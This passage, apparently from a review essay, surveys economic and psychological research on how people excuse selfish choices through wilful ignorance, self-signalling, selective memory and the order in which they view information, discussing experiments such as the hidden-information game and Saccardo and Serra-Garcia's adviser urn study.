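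A researcher could test this by presenting the different kinds of excuse weeks apart, with different experimenters. If a link between the kinds of excuse appeared, people would seem to be keeping track of how many excuses they have made, which requires some awareness of making them.

The present evidence better supports the view that excuses depend largely on the situation. Each of these experiments offers participants one particular excuse, and different people take different ones. People with a general disposition to search for excuses would not need to wait for one that suited them. The results fit better with people using a convenient thought when it comes to mind than with people going through the available thoughts until one works.

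### When uncertainty makes people more honest

In a series of experiments reported in *People Are More Moral in Uncertain Environments*, Chen and Zhong (2025) found that people behaved more morally when they were uncertain, which suggests that uncertainty does not always supply excuses.

In their main experiment, a participant imagines rolling a die to pick one of six boxes and privately notes the number. In some rounds the payments in the boxes vary, so that three might hold 40 yuan and three nothing, and in others all six boxes hold the same amount. The experimenters then reveal that one box also holds a bonus of 4 yuan (about 55 US cents) and ask which box she picked. She can lie to claim the bonus with no risk of detection. Lying doesn't change her chance of getting the 40 yuan, because the boxes that hold it are chosen at random.

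Feng and Huang (2025), in *A Comment on "People Are More Moral in Uncertain Environments"*, repeated this with 120 students in Wuhan. If everyone were honest, about 17% would report the bonus box, but 66% did when the payments were uncertain and about 84% did when they were certain. Assuming everyone who picked the bonus box said so, about 59% of the others lied under uncertainty and 80% under certainty. The difference in lying was large when the uncertain payments were far apart (40 yuan or nothing) and small when they were close together (22 or 18 yuan).

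Chen and Zhong attribute this to anxiety. People waiting on an uncertain outcome behave as if being good could help bring about a better one, although they know it can't. The effect was weaker when the uncertain outcomes were other people's instead of the participant's own, and when the act was less morally significant.

Feng and Huang then ran the lottery separately from the box game. Another 121 students first picked a brick that hid their uncertain payment, then played the box game for the 4 yuan alone. This time 69% reported the bonus box when their payment was uncertain and 70% when it was certain. Uncertainty no longer made a difference once the dishonest answer did not name the box that held the lottery payment.

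They offer two possible reasons. People may think about the two choices together only when the same boxes are involved, so that anxiety about one affects the other. Or they may feel, wrongly, that a box which already holds a bonus is unlikely to hold the 40 yuan as well, and so avoid it. The second would mean that the original result had little to do with morality. Neither reason explains very well how the difference disappeared. If separating the choices had simply removed the influence of uncertainty, people facing uncertainty should have lied as often as people did under certainty in the original game. Instead, lying under uncertainty hardly changed, and lying under certainty became less common. The two versions used different students, so this may be chance. In a registered follow-up, *How does uncertainty influence moral behaviors?*, the researchers plan to repeat the original design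 in a Western country and to test more directly whether thinking about the two choices together matters.

Exley's result and Chen and Zhong's can both be right, because the uncertainty is relevant to the moral choice only in Exley's experiment. There, the student doesn't know whether her donation will reach the Red Cross, which is a reason to give less, and she can exaggerate it. In the box game, a participant's uncertainty about her own payment has no bearing on whether it is wrong to lie about the 4 yuan, so she can't use it as an excuse. If Chen and Zhong are right, it gives her a superstitious reason to behave well.

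Whether people make excuses or behave well doesn't depend only on whether the risk is someone else's or their own. Exley's students, like the participants in Lyon, also became more tolerant of risk to their own money when the alternative was a donation. But for them, choosing the donation meant giving up the lottery, whereas in the box game the participant keeps her lottery whether she lies or not. Honesty costs her 4 yuan, and she can still hope that it will bring her luck.

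## How can a person be fooled by an excuse they picked themselves?

Someone who doesn't click the button in the hidden-information game may satisfy a stranger who wasn't there by saying "I didn't know", but she knows that she chose not to click. Grossman and van der Weele ask why ignorance still works as an excuse when the person chose it. A donor who exaggerates the risk that her gift will fail has the same problem, since she has to believe the exaggeration or at least not notice it.

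Economists and philosophers have proposed four accounts of how an excuse people pick themselves could work. In some the person is fooled, but in others she judges herself fairly accurately and the excuse still helps her.

### A moral rule that people try to get around

A shopper is glad of any information on whether grapes taste good, but she is often less glad to learn how the growers treat farm workers. If she wanted the workers to be well treated in the same way as she wants good grapes, she would welcome both kinds of information equally. Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, explains the difference by treating morality as a constraint, a rule that limits what a person may do for her own benefit. "People pursue preferences; they seek to circumvent constraints", he writes.

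In his model, an activity gives a person enjoyment *v*, between 0 and 1, and does harm of size 1 with probability *q*. Someone with moral preferences gets *v* − *q* from the activity, so she goes ahead if *q* is no greater than *v*. Someone who follows a moral rule gets all of *v* if *q* is within a limit, and refrains otherwise. If the limit equals *v*, the two people behave identically for any given *q*.

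A person with moral preferences and a rule-follower behave differently once they can choose what to learn. The person with moral preferences takes all the free information she can get, because it helps her avoid doing harm. The rule-follower only wants permission, so she has no reason to learn more if *q* is already within her limit. If it isn't, she looks for evidence that will bring it down to the limit.

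Rabin illustrates this with a person who meets paupers, half of whom deserve help. Giving a dollar to a deserving pauper does 4 units of good, giving it to an undeserving one does 1 unit of harm, and keeping it is worth 1 unit to her. Under her rule, she must give if the pauper has more than a 40% chance of being deserving. If she knows nothing about him, the chance is 50%, so she has to give.

Now suppose she can study him as closely as she likes and stop at any point. She might look for signs that he drinks, and stop as soon as her estimate of the chance that he is deserving falls to 40%. If she draws honest conclusions, her estimates must average 50%, so some searches will convince her that he is deserving. At best, she ends at 40% in five searches out of six and becomes certain that he is deserving in the sixth. (Rabin's paper gives four in five, which doesn't average 50%.) She then keeps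 her dollar in five meetings out of six, although half the paupers deserve it.

The person believes only what their evidence supports, but they are biased in what evidence they collect and when they stop. A firm has a similar reason not to test its products if the law only forbids it to sell goods it knows are dangerous.

Some evidence fits this account well. In the hidden-information game, people who turn down free information behave differently when someone forces it on them, which they would not do if they cared directly about the outcome. Rabin also predicts that people will judge more fairly if they think a question through before they know which answer would benefit them. He cites experiments by George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues, in which participants negotiated over a legal dispute for real stakes. The disputes cost far less when participants read the case before learning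 which side they were on.

The people who paid to keep a donation envelope closed fit Rabin's model less well. Nobody in the model breaks her own rule, so someone who would take the money even when fully informed has no rule against taking it and no reason to pay for ignorance. Yet the participants who paid most were the selfish ones. To explain them, the model would need a rule that people can break but feel some guilt about breaking.

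Rabin recognises that his model doesn't solve the puzzle on its own. It works only if the person is unaware that she is steering her beliefs, or is aware and doesn't mind. If she noticed the steering and disapproved of it as much as of the harm, she would gather the same information as someone with moral preferences, and would no longer have the excuse.

He thinks unawareness is more plausible, because few people openly tell themselves that they are staying ignorant in order to feel justified. He cites Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim (1979), whose physiological measurements indicated that people could register an unwelcome signal and still keep it out of consciousness. He also quotes George Ainslie, who describes something between not noticing and not minding, in which a person turns her attention away from a fact and so evades her rule without breaking it, much as Congress stops the official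 clock when it is about to miss a deadline.

The unaware rule-follower meets all four conditions for exploiting her own judgment. She has a standard, she passes it only because she searched selectively, she searched in order to pass, and she would object if she noticed. The rule-follower who doesn't mind fails the fourth condition. The mathematics is the same for both, so behaviour that fits the model can't show which kind of person someone is.

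### Why ignorance can look better than informed selfishness

Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec (2003) proposed a model in which one part of a person makes decisions and another part judges them. The judging part can't observe her motives directly, so it infers them from what she does. Her choices therefore change her opinion of herself, and she may choose with that in mind. Economists call this self-signalling.

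Grossman and van der Weele apply the idea to ignorance. In their model a person's utility is

*u* = *a*(*θW* − *c*) − *kI* + *µ*E[*θ* | *σ*, *a*; *s*]

where

- *a* is 1 if she does a generous act and 0 if she doesn't, and *c* is what the act costs her
- *W* is the good the act does for others, which is either *w* (more than *c*) or nothing
- *θ* is how altruistic she is, from 0 to 1
- *I* is 1 if she finds out what *W* is and 0 if she doesn't, and *k* is the cost of finding out
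- *µ* is how much she cares about her image
- E[*θ* | *σ*, *a*; *s*] is the judge's best estimate of her altruism, based on what she knew (*σ*), what she did (*a*) and how people of each type behave (*s*).

Grossman and van der Weele show that behaviour can settle into a pattern where people above some threshold of altruism find out what *W* is and do the generous act if it helps, while people below it stay ignorant and keep their money. A further group is wholly selfish and doesn't care about image. If information is free, some of this group look and some don't, but all of them keep the money.

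To illustrate the judge's reasoning with invented numbers, suppose 20 people in 100 are wholly selfish and half of those look. The other 80 are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in altruism, and the threshold is 0.5. If the generous act would help, the judge sees three kinds of conduct.

| Conduct | Who behaves this way | Average altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Looked and was generous | 40 people above the threshold | 0.75 |
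| Didn't look and kept the money | 40 people below the threshold, 10 wholly selfish | 0.20 |
| Looked and kept the money | 10 wholly selfish people | 0 |

A judge who reasons perfectly and knows that the person chose not to look should still rate her at 0.20, not 0. The excuse works even though the judge recognizes it as an excuse, because mildly altruistic people also avoid looking, whereas only the wholly selfish look, see the harm and take the money.

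A person just below the threshold stays ignorant because she knows that if she learned her generosity would help, she would pay for it rather than be classed with the wholly selfish. She can therefore truthfully say, in Grossman and van der Weele's words, "if I had found out, I would have behaved prosocially".

In this example, only some of the people who stay ignorant get a flattering rating. A person with an altruism of 0.05 gets a rating of 0.20, which is too kind. A person with an altruism of 0.45 also gets 0.20, which is too harsh, but she accepts it to save the cost of the generous act. The judge is right on average. Therefore only the least altruistic avoiders satisfy the second condition, that the plan passes because of something wrong with the judging. If the judge knew how little they care, their rating would fall. Avoiders nearer the threshold have a standard and avoid an expensive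 test of it, but they gain nothing from the mistaken rating.

The model also doesn't guarantee that ignorance will work as an excuse. For it to work, the act must be likely enough to help that looking is a real risk. Grossman and van der Weele also find a second stable pattern, in which ignorance looks *worse* than informed selfishness and nobody who cares about image stays ignorant if looking takes little effort. They leave the question of which pattern people follow to experiments.

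Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, a review of the economics of self-image, state the same requirement, that ignorance followed by selfishness has to be less damning than informed selfishness. They add that it may be easier to explain away ("I wasn't really paying attention") or harder to remember. They also consider a naive judge, who forgets that choosing ignorance is itself a bad sign. A naive judge is the clearer case of someone getting fooled, because a rational judge can't be wrong on average. Bénabou and Henkel see good evidence for partial naivety. People who selectively recall good feedback end up with a higher average opinion of their own intelligence or professional ability, and people who use fairly transparent excuses, such as hiring an agent to be selfish for them, feel less responsible.

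### Experiments on self-signalling

Grossman and van der Weele tested the model with two experiments. In the first, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, some deciders could click to see the other person's payoffs before choosing, as in the original game. Others first chose what they would do under each of the two payoff tables and could then click to learn which table applied. If people look in order to choose well, more of them should look before choosing, but if they stay ignorant to protect their self-image, more should look afterwards, because by then their choices have already shown what they would do to another person.

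Of those who could look beforehand, 54% stayed ignorant, compared with 26% of those who could look only afterwards (p = 0.013, one-sided). Models in which people care only about outcomes predict the opposite.

The self-signalling model gives this prediction only if most people are curious about information that they have no reason to avoid. Grossman and van der Weele assume that they are, and cite other studies in which people sought information that did not benefit them. The procedure may also have contributed, because having to enter a choice for each table makes participants think about both, which may make them more likely to notice the button or want to know the answer.

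In the second experiment, in Frankfurt, deciders could earn €10 from the selfish option or €6 from the other. Information was free for one group and cost 50 cents for another, while a third group had to pay 50 cents to stay ignorant. Charging for information more than doubled the rate of ignorance, and charging for ignorance more than halved it. Even so, 4 of the 33 deciders (12%) paid to stay ignorant. They had to click a button marked "Not Reveal", so they can hardly have overlooked the choice. With so few people, the true share could be as low as 4% or as high as 28%.

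More direct evidence for self-signalling is scarce. In *Understanding moral wiggle room* (2023), tho Pesch describes an experiment, published in 2015, in which Grossman varied what other people would learn about a choice and how likely the choice was to take effect. Grossman found evidence that people cared about their social image but not their self-image. Grossman and van der Weele's *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017) nevertheless concludes that their own results and several earlier ones support self-signalling. Exley and Kessler (2023) attributed at most about a third of the ignorance to image concerns of any kind, so self-signalling explains a limited part of it even if it does occur.

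### How other people judge the wilfully ignorant

The model assumes that a fair-minded judge will think better of a person who didn't look than of one who looked and took the money. Researchers can test this by asking people with no stake in the answer.

Other people do judge selfishness more leniently when it comes with chosen ignorance. According to Grossman and van der Weele, participants in a study by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2008) rated a selfish choice as more socially appropriate if the decider had deliberately stayed unaware of its consequences. Julian Conrads and Bernd Irlenbusch (2011) found that receivers in the ultimatum game, who can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, rejected unequal offers less often if the proposer had chosen not to know what the receiver would get. In the Frankfurt experiment, too, receivers rated selfish deciders as more social if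 they had chosen not to know the consequences than if they had known them.

However, observers only partly accept the excuse. Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber (2014) let third parties pay to punish dictators. The third parties punished an unfair outcome less if the dictator had chosen not to know, but when the outcome was fair, they punished dictators who had stayed ignorant more than those who had looked.

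Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025) review the psychological research in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* and also find that people blame the wilfully ignorant less than those who knew, and more than those who were ignorant by accident. They suggest three inferences that could explain the extra blame compared with accidental ignorance. An observer may suspect that a person who avoided a fact already had some idea of it, and may also conclude that the person would have done the same thing anyway or doesn't care much about others.

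The second inference bears on Grossman and van der Weele's model. In one of the studies reviewed, participants read about a chief executive who launched a harmful product without knowing that it was harmful. They thought he was more likely to have launched it anyway if he had chosen not to know than if he had simply been unaware. When the researchers told participants what he would have done, it mattered less whether his ignorance was deliberate. Participants treated avoidance as a sign of character, but a weaker one than knowingly causing harm. The judge in the model treats it the same way.

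This leniency may be justified, since about two in five avoiders would have been generous if informed, according to the rough estimate from the pooled experiments. But a person has evidence about herself that observers lack, such as the reluctance she felt when she saw the button. If she judges herself only by the observers' standard, she leaves that evidence out.

### An earlier self who loses the bad news

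Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2002) model a person as an earlier self who receives news and a later self who has to act, remembering only what the earlier self passed on. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, adapt this model to an adviser who earns a commission for recommending a particular product. Before making a recommendation, she receives a signal that may show that a different product would be better for her client.

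In their version, the adviser notices the signal with probability *λ*, because attention is limited. If she notices that it is unwelcome, her earlier self can suppress it, which she does with probability *p*. The later self then has no memory of a signal, and can't tell whether she missed it or suppressed it. If a signal is unwelcome with probability *φ* to begin with, she should believe that the unremembered signal was unwelcome with probability

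*r* = [*λpφ* + (1 − *λ*)*φ*] / [*λpφ* + (1 − *λ*)]

The top of the fraction counts unwelcome signals that she suppressed or missed. The bottom counts every signal she doesn't remember, including welcome ones that she missed.

Suppose a person receives 100 signals, half of them unwelcome, and her earlier self suppresses every unwelcome signal she notices. If she notices 80% of signals, she suppresses 40 unwelcome ones and misses 10 of each kind. Her later self has no memory of 60 signals, 50 of them unwelcome, so *r* is 0.83. If she notices only 40%, she suppresses 20 unwelcome signals and misses 30 of each kind. Her later self then has no memory of 80 signals, 50 of them unwelcome, so *r* is 0.63.

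A blank memory is therefore less suspicious in someone who often fails to notice things, so her later self is easier to fool. This affects her advice because the later self recommends the incentivised product only if the commission is at least *r* times the moral cost of giving bad advice. If the commission is 60 cents and the moral cost is 90 cents, she would refuse with an *r* of 0.83 (a minimum commission of 75 cents) and go ahead with an *r* of 0.63 (about 56 cents).

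The same logic limits how much the earlier self can hide. Suppose the commission is 60 cents and the later self's moral cost could be anything up to a dollar. To be sure the later self will go ahead, the earlier self has to keep *r* at 0.6 or below. If the earlier self notices 80% of signals, she can suppress only one unwelcome signal in eight. If she notices 40%, she can suppress three in four. If she suppressed more than that, the later self would have good reason to distrust the blank.

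The later self may know all this about her own habits, but the trick still works because she can't tell what happened in the present case. Philosophers, among them Alfred Mele, have asked whether someone who *intends* to deceive herself can succeed, since the intention might reveal the deception to her. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's model assumes that she can, and they tested this assumption experimentally with thousands of participants acting as advisers.

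Most of the evidence that people forget unwelcome facts in this way comes from outside the hidden-information game. Bénabou and Henkel cite studies in which people remembered their moral acts better than their selfish ones, and others in which people forgot bad feedback about their intelligence. These findings show that memory is biased, but not that anything like a plan produced the bias.

The account explains the hidden-information game poorly. The decider declines to click and chooses the money moments later, so she is unlikely to have forgotten her first decision. The account works better over longer periods. A shopper who skimmed an article about a clothing factory in the spring may sincerely not remember in the autumn whether it mentioned children.

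The later self approves the act by her own standard, but only because she lacks a fact. The earlier self withheld that fact to get her approval, and the later self might well object if she learned this. This meets all four conditions, but only if the two selves count as one person with one standard. In the model their moral costs differ, and an earlier self who suppresses the signal does so because her own moral cost is lower than the commission. The act is therefore acceptable by her own standard, and she is manipulating a later self whose morals are stricter.

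### A duty only to act on what one knows

Spiekermann and Weiss (2016), in *Objective and subjective compliance*, argue that the puzzle disappears if we look more closely at what people think they owe each other. A norm such as "reward good work" can mean "reward work that *was* good" or "reward work you *believe* was good". Spiekermann and Weiss call people who follow the first reading objective compliers and people who follow the second subjective compliers. An objective complier wants all the information she can get, because ignorance doesn't change what she owes, whereas a subjective complier can change what she owes by staying ignorant.

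They give the example of an employer deciding on a bonus for an employee who is about to leave. She can ask two clients for a reference. Both are honest but don't always reply. One is the employee's friend, who replies only if he has something good to say. The other dislikes the employee and replies only if he has something bad to say. If she asks only the second client, a reply lets her pay less, and silence leaves her as uncertain as before.

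This works only if her norm is what Spiekermann and Weiss call coarse-grained: it prescribes one amount for a good employee, another for a bad one, and a single amount for every degree of uncertainty. Their experiment shows why. High performers in a quiz had €20 to divide with someone who was equally likely to be a high or a low performer. In an earlier survey, the most common view was that a high performer should get €10 and a low performer €5. The average, €7.50, is a natural amount for someone who doesn't know.

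Dictators could open one of two silver envelopes and one of two gold ones. If the receiver was a low performer, one silver envelope revealed it, and if he was a high performer, one gold envelope did. Opening a silver envelope thus had a 25% chance of showing that the receiver was a low performer, which would lower the fair amount from €7.50 to €5. If the envelope was empty, a dictator with a coarse-grained norm still owed €7.50, so opening it could only save her money.

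A person who adjusts to every change in the odds saves nothing on average. An empty silver envelope lowers the chance that the receiver is a low performer from one half to one third, which raises the fair amount to €8.33. With a 25% chance of €5 and a 75% chance of €8.33, the average is still €7.50.

In an experiment in Cologne, 48 dictators committed to an amount for a low performer and an amount for a high performer before they knew about the envelopes. They knew that a receiver whose type remained uncertain would get the average of the two. Of the 30 whose amounts differed, 43% opened only a silver envelope and 30% opened one of each. About three times as many opened only silver as opened only gold. The 17 who had committed the same amount to both types, and so had no financial stake in the answer, mostly opened both kinds.

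Many of these dictators actively sought information when it could only reduce what they owed. This supports Spiekermann and Weiss's view that people want a lower obligation and choose ignorance only where it gets them one. Ignorance does so in the hidden-information game, because a person who thinks that fairness binds her only if she knows she is hurting someone can't reduce her duty by clicking, and may increase it.

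As Spiekermann and Weiss acknowledge, the experiment doesn't test whether people hold coarse-grained norms, because the rules fixed the payment under uncertainty. The dictators couldn't change their promises afterwards, so opening only the silver envelope was also the best way to keep more money. Someone who didn't care about the norm but regretted her generous promise would have done the same. Seven of the ten silver-only dictators who explained their choice mentioned money, though one wrote that it allowed a larger payoff without a bad conscience.

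Their argument for why norms should be coarse-grained also applies better to social norms than to private conscience. They point out that nobody can enforce a norm that distinguishes a 60% belief from a 70% belief, because nobody can observe that difference in another person. But a person judging herself has some idea of how sure she is.

On this account the second and fourth conditions fail. The subjective complier applies her standard correctly to what she knows, and she wouldn't mind anyone seeing how she did it. She may be wrong not to find out more, but only by a standard she doesn't hold. Spiekermann and Weiss suggest that societies could change this by adopting what they call meta-norms, which would require people to make a reasonable effort to find out the facts before they act. Another remedy would be norms that require generosity unless there is good evidence that it isn't needed.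 A selfish person would then have to look for evidence to be excused.

### Would people object if they noticed?

Rabin's rule-follower and the subjective complier are almost the same. Both obey a rule that depends on what they believe, and both collect the evidence that loosens it. The main difference is that Rabin thinks the rule-follower probably doesn't notice what she is doing, while Spiekermann and Weiss think the subjective complier understands what she is doing and sees nothing to object to.

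Grossman and van der Weele's timing experiment gives some evidence on whether people stay ignorant because of self-signalling or a lenient norm. Of the deciders who had to choose before they could look at the other person's payoffs, 17 chose the selfish option in both payoff tables. If such a person feels guilty only about harm she knows of, she still has a reason not to look, because she might learn that she has just hurt somebody. If she avoids information to protect her self-image, looking can do no further damage, since she has already chosen to take the money even if it hurts the other person. Only 29% of the 17 stayed ignorant, which fits self-signalling better. But the group is very small, and some of them may not have cared about the other person at all.

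Rabin suggests telling people that they are picking whichever idea of fairness suits them, which he expects may reduce the bias. A person with a sincerely lenient norm would have no reason to change. The nearest evidence is from Haisley and Weber's experiment, where dictators stopped being optimistic about the ambiguous lottery once they were held to the view of ambiguity they had taken when nothing was at stake. Their optimism depended on not comparing the two views, as it would if they were fooling themselves. By contrast, the Cologne dictator who wrote about his or her conscience could state the reason for the choice openly and still be comfortable with it.

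## Do people seek out what will bend their judgment, and does it then bend?

A financial adviser who learns about her commission before she studies the products can read every figure with the commission in mind. If she learns about it afterwards, she has already formed an opinion and may have to go against it to recommend the product that pays her. In *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020), participants recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on their recommendation. They were more likely to give biased advice if they learned about the commission before rather than after evaluating the investments.

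A purely greedy adviser would in either case recommend whatever paid her. Gneezy and colleagues attribute the difference to self-deception, which lets advisers favour themselves and still see themselves as ethical. But the experimenters set the order, so the result doesn't show whether an adviser would choose that order herself.

### Two urns and a 15-cent commission

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers choose the order, in online experiments with 8,923 advisers. Each adviser recommends one of two urns to a client who knows nothing about either. Each urn holds five balls, and the client earns the value of one ball drawn at random from the urn he picks. Urn A holds three $2 balls and two worthless ones, for an average of $1.20. A coin toss that the adviser doesn't see decides whether urn B holds four $2 balls and one worthless one, for an average of $1.60, or two $2 balls and three worthless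 ones, for an average of 80 cents.

At the start the urns are equally good, and the chance that urn B is the bad version is 50%. The computer then draws a ball from urn B and shows it to the adviser. If the ball is worthless, that chance rises to 75%, and B's average value falls to $1.00. If the ball is worth $2, the chance falls to a third, and B's average value rises to about $1.33.

The adviser also earns 15 cents for recommending one particular urn. If that urn is B and she has seen a worthless ball, recommending it costs her client 20 cents on average. If it is A and she has seen a $2 ball, recommending it costs him about 13 cents. Across the experiments, 84% of clients followed the advice, so bad advice usually did harm.

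The experimenters first fixed the order in which 299 advisers saw the commission and the ball. When the two favoured different urns, 79% of those who saw the commission first recommended the urn that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the ball first (p = 0.007). When both favoured the same urn, the order made no detectable difference (89% and 86%). Everyone saw the commission again on the screen where they made their recommendation, so the effect doesn't depend on forgetting it.

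In an additional test, advisers who saw the ball and the commission on the same screen behaved much like those who saw the commission first. Seeing the ball seems to protect the client only if the adviser forms an impression of it before learning the commission. Even then the protection is modest, since 62% of the advisers who saw the ball first still gave the advice that paid them.

### Which order people want

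Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then let nearly 6,000 advisers choose which information to see first. For some advisers, choosing one of the orders cost 5 cents, a third of the commission.

| Version | Advisers | Chose commission first | Chose ball first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, general online participants | 2,574 | 55% | 45% |
| Free choice, people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law | 712 | 45% | 55% |
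| Commission first costs 5 cents | 1,562 | 41% | 59% |
| Ball first costs 5 cents | 1,067 | 70% | 30% |

Most people prefer one order over the other, so the even split under free choice does not mean that most chose at random. About 41% would pay to see the commission first and about 30% would pay to see the ball first. The remaining 29% or so take whichever order is free.

Greed alone gives an adviser no reason to pay to see the commission before the evidence, because she will see it before she makes her recommendation anyway and can then recommend the urn that pays her. She might be paying for cognitive flexibility, the freedom to give unwelcome evidence little attention or weight. If she already knows that urn B pays her, for example, she can glance at a worthless ball and move on.

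An adviser might also choose to see the commission first out of curiosity. When asked why, about 36% of the advisers who chose that order said they were interested in the commission, which fits either explanation. Advisers who gave more selfish advice in a separate task did choose the commission first more often, as we would expect if they wanted flexibility. But the link is weak, since someone one standard deviation more selfish than average was only 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to choose that order.

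In another experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia kept the price of seeing the commission first at 5 cents and varied the commission. The share of advisers who paid was 13% when the commission was 1 cent, 41% when it was 15 cents and 44% when it was 30 cents. The researchers interpret the 13% figure as evidence that people want flexibility less when they have less to gain from it. They suggest that the share levels off because a large enough commission may no longer feel like a moral dilemma.

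However, the 13% paid 5 cents when the commission could earn them only 1 cent, so they must have had some other reason, such as curiosity or carelessness. Some of the 41% probably had the same reason. People may also be more curious about a larger commission, so the rise from 13% to 41% may not all come from a demand for flexibility.

To keep curiosity from influencing the choice, the experimenters had 498 other people decide whether an adviser would see her commission or the drawn ball first. These people never learned which urn paid her or which ball was drawn. Among those who earned 15 cents if the adviser recommended the urn that paid her, 58% chose to show her the commission first, compared with 44% of those who earned 15 cents if she recommended the better urn for the client (p = 0.001).

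At least some people therefore foresee how the order affects an adviser. If everyone had foreseen this and cared only about their own 15 cents, the figures would have been 100% and 0%. The 14-point difference means at least one person in seven responded to the incentive, and the rest may have been guessing or following a habit.

### What the order did to the advice

If advisers who choose to see the commission first give more selfish advice, that may be only because they are more selfish people. To separate the effect of the order from the kind of person who chooses it, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia gave each adviser her chosen order with 75% probability and the opposite order otherwise.

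The table covers cases where the ball and the commission favoured different urns. It shows how much more often, in percentage points, each group of advisers recommended the urn that paid them than the most honest group did. The most honest group was the advisers who wanted to see the ball first and did.

| What the adviser wanted | Saw commission first | Saw ball first |
|---|---|---|
| Commission first | 19.5 | about 10 |
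| Ball first | about 9 | 0 |

Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who had chosen to see the commission first were 19.5 points more self-serving than those who had not. Among advisers who got the opposite order, the gap was 0.3 points.

The table suggests that the preferences mattered even though the gap vanished, and that the order mattered about as much. When both groups saw the same order, advisers who wanted to see the commission first were roughly 10 points more self-serving than the others. Seeing the commission first added roughly 10 points for either group. When everyone gets the order they didn't want, these two influences cancel out.

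About half of the difference between the two groups therefore comes from differences between the people in them, and the rest from the conditions they chose. Advisers who sought the commission-first order and got it were 9.8 percentage points more likely to give the advice that paid them than similar advisers who sought it and didn't get it. This is the best evidence that people's judgment, or at least their conduct, bends under conditions they chose.

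The sums are small, but raising the stakes tenfold or a hundredfold did not significantly change the effect of the order. Only 385 advisers faced the higher stakes, 110 of them the highest, so a moderate change could have gone undetected.

### How far beliefs moved

Self-deception should affect what advisers believe as well as what they recommend. After each adviser made her recommendation, the experimenters asked her how likely it was that urn B was the bad version. They scored how strongly her answer responded to the ball. A score of 1 means she changed her estimate exactly as much as probability theory requires, and 0 means she ignored the ball.

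The next table covers advisers who got the order they had chosen. An unwelcome ball is one that counts against the urn that pays the adviser.

| | Chose commission first | Chose ball first |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an unwelcome ball | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Response to a welcome ball | 0.32 | 0.44 |

All advisers responded too little, and less to unwelcome balls than to welcome ones. Advisers who saw the commission first responded less to both kinds than those who saw it later. The difference between the orders is statistically significant for each kind of ball, but it didn't appear for either kind among advisers who got the order they didn't want.

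These figures are consistent with people simply paying less attention to whatever they see second. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also propose that advisers exploit this low attention to suppress bad news. If so, seeing the commission first should reduce advisers' response to unwelcome balls more than to welcome ones. In the full data, the response fell less for unwelcome balls (0.08) than for welcome ones (0.12).

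The pattern reversed by a small margin once the researchers left out advisers whose beliefs had moved in the wrong direction. The falls were then 0.05 and 0.04, and only the fall for unwelcome balls came near significance (p = 0.078). The researchers call the evidence for extra suppression suggestive but weak, and even that may overstate it. The evidence comes from worthless balls, which an adviser has to dismiss if she wants to recommend urn B. After a $2 ball, she can justify recommending urn A because its contents are certain, so she may not need to misjudge urn B.

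Beliefs also moved little. After a worthless ball, the correct answer is 75%. A score of 0.27 corresponds to an answer of about 57%, and a score of 0.35 to about 59%. This two-point difference looks too small to explain the 10-point difference in advice, although a few advisers may have changed their minds a lot. If one adviser in ten had dropped from 70% to 50% and nobody else had moved, the average would also have fallen by two points.

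On average, advisers who saw a worthless ball thought urn B was probably the worse one, and a majority of those with a commission for B recommended it. Many must have known they were giving doubtful advice. Others may have bent a belief the experimenters didn't measure, such as how wrong it is to steer a client towards the worse urn. The experimenters asked about beliefs after the recommendation, so some answers may be justifications that advisers thought of later.

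### Can someone deceive herself on purpose?

Mele and other philosophers have argued that intending to deceive oneself can defeat the attempt. If it does so here, seeing the commission first should no longer bias an adviser who chose that order so that she could give the ball less weight.

Advisers who sought that order were still 9.8 points more self-serving when they got it. The effect may be smaller than when experimenters imposed the order, which raised self-serving advice by 17 points. But that experiment was small, and the plausible range for its estimate is 6 to 28 points, so the two effects may not differ.

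Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also compare the 17 points with a gap of 23.5 points among online advisers who chose freely and got the order they wanted. The comparison favours their conclusion that intention does little to hinder self-deception, but it isn't a fair test, because the 23.5 points include differences between the kinds of people who want each order, while the 17 points come from random assignment alone.

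The result rules out the claim that people can never bias their own judgment by choosing the conditions in which they form it. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that nobody can directly talk herself into a belief she knows to be false, because the advisers didn't have to do that. They arranged to see the evidence when it would influence them less, much as someone who sets her clock ten minutes fast still leaves the house earlier, despite knowing she did so.

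It is also uncertain whether they intended to deceive themselves. One adviser wanted to know the commission early in order to be "less tempted by the randomized drawing of product B". This adviser seems to have feared that seeing a ball would tempt them to be generous, and wanted to decide before that could happen. Someone like that is committing to being selfish, not confused about what is best for the client, and learning the commission first could help them do so without changing any of their beliefs.

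The two-selves model has a similar implication, because its adviser is evading scruples she will have later, not a standard she holds when she makes the plan.

### Choosing a source that stays silent

People can also arrange their own ignorance by choosing to listen to someone who keeps quiet.

In *The Social Construction of Ignorance* (2023), Ivan Soraperra and colleagues paired deciders, who didn't know how their choice would affect someone else, with senders who did. The senders withheld almost 30% of the inconvenient information, and about a third of the deciders avoided senders who passed it on. Deciders made more selfish choices than people in a comparison setting who could get the information themselves.

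A decider who cares about the other person makes a mistake by avoiding an honest sender. Suppose one sender always reports bad news and another never does. If the first stays quiet, the decider knows she can take the larger payment without hurting anyone. She learns nothing from the second sender's silence. If she chooses the second sender, she gives up the chance to learn that the larger payment is harmless, and her conscience stays clear only if she doesn't ask.

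However, about two thirds of the deciders did not avoid honest senders, and those who did may have had another motive. Some people dislike whoever brings them bad news, and would avoid that person even if they had nothing to gain or excuse.

In an earlier version, *Shooting the Messenger* (Shalvi, Soraperra and colleagues, 2019), advisers competed with each other and suppressed about a quarter of the inconvenient information. Advisers who would themselves have put the money first tended to withhold the facts, and they did not do so as a strategy for winning customers. A market then matches deciders who prefer to avoid the facts with advisers who prefer to withhold them, without either side having to plan or mention a deception.

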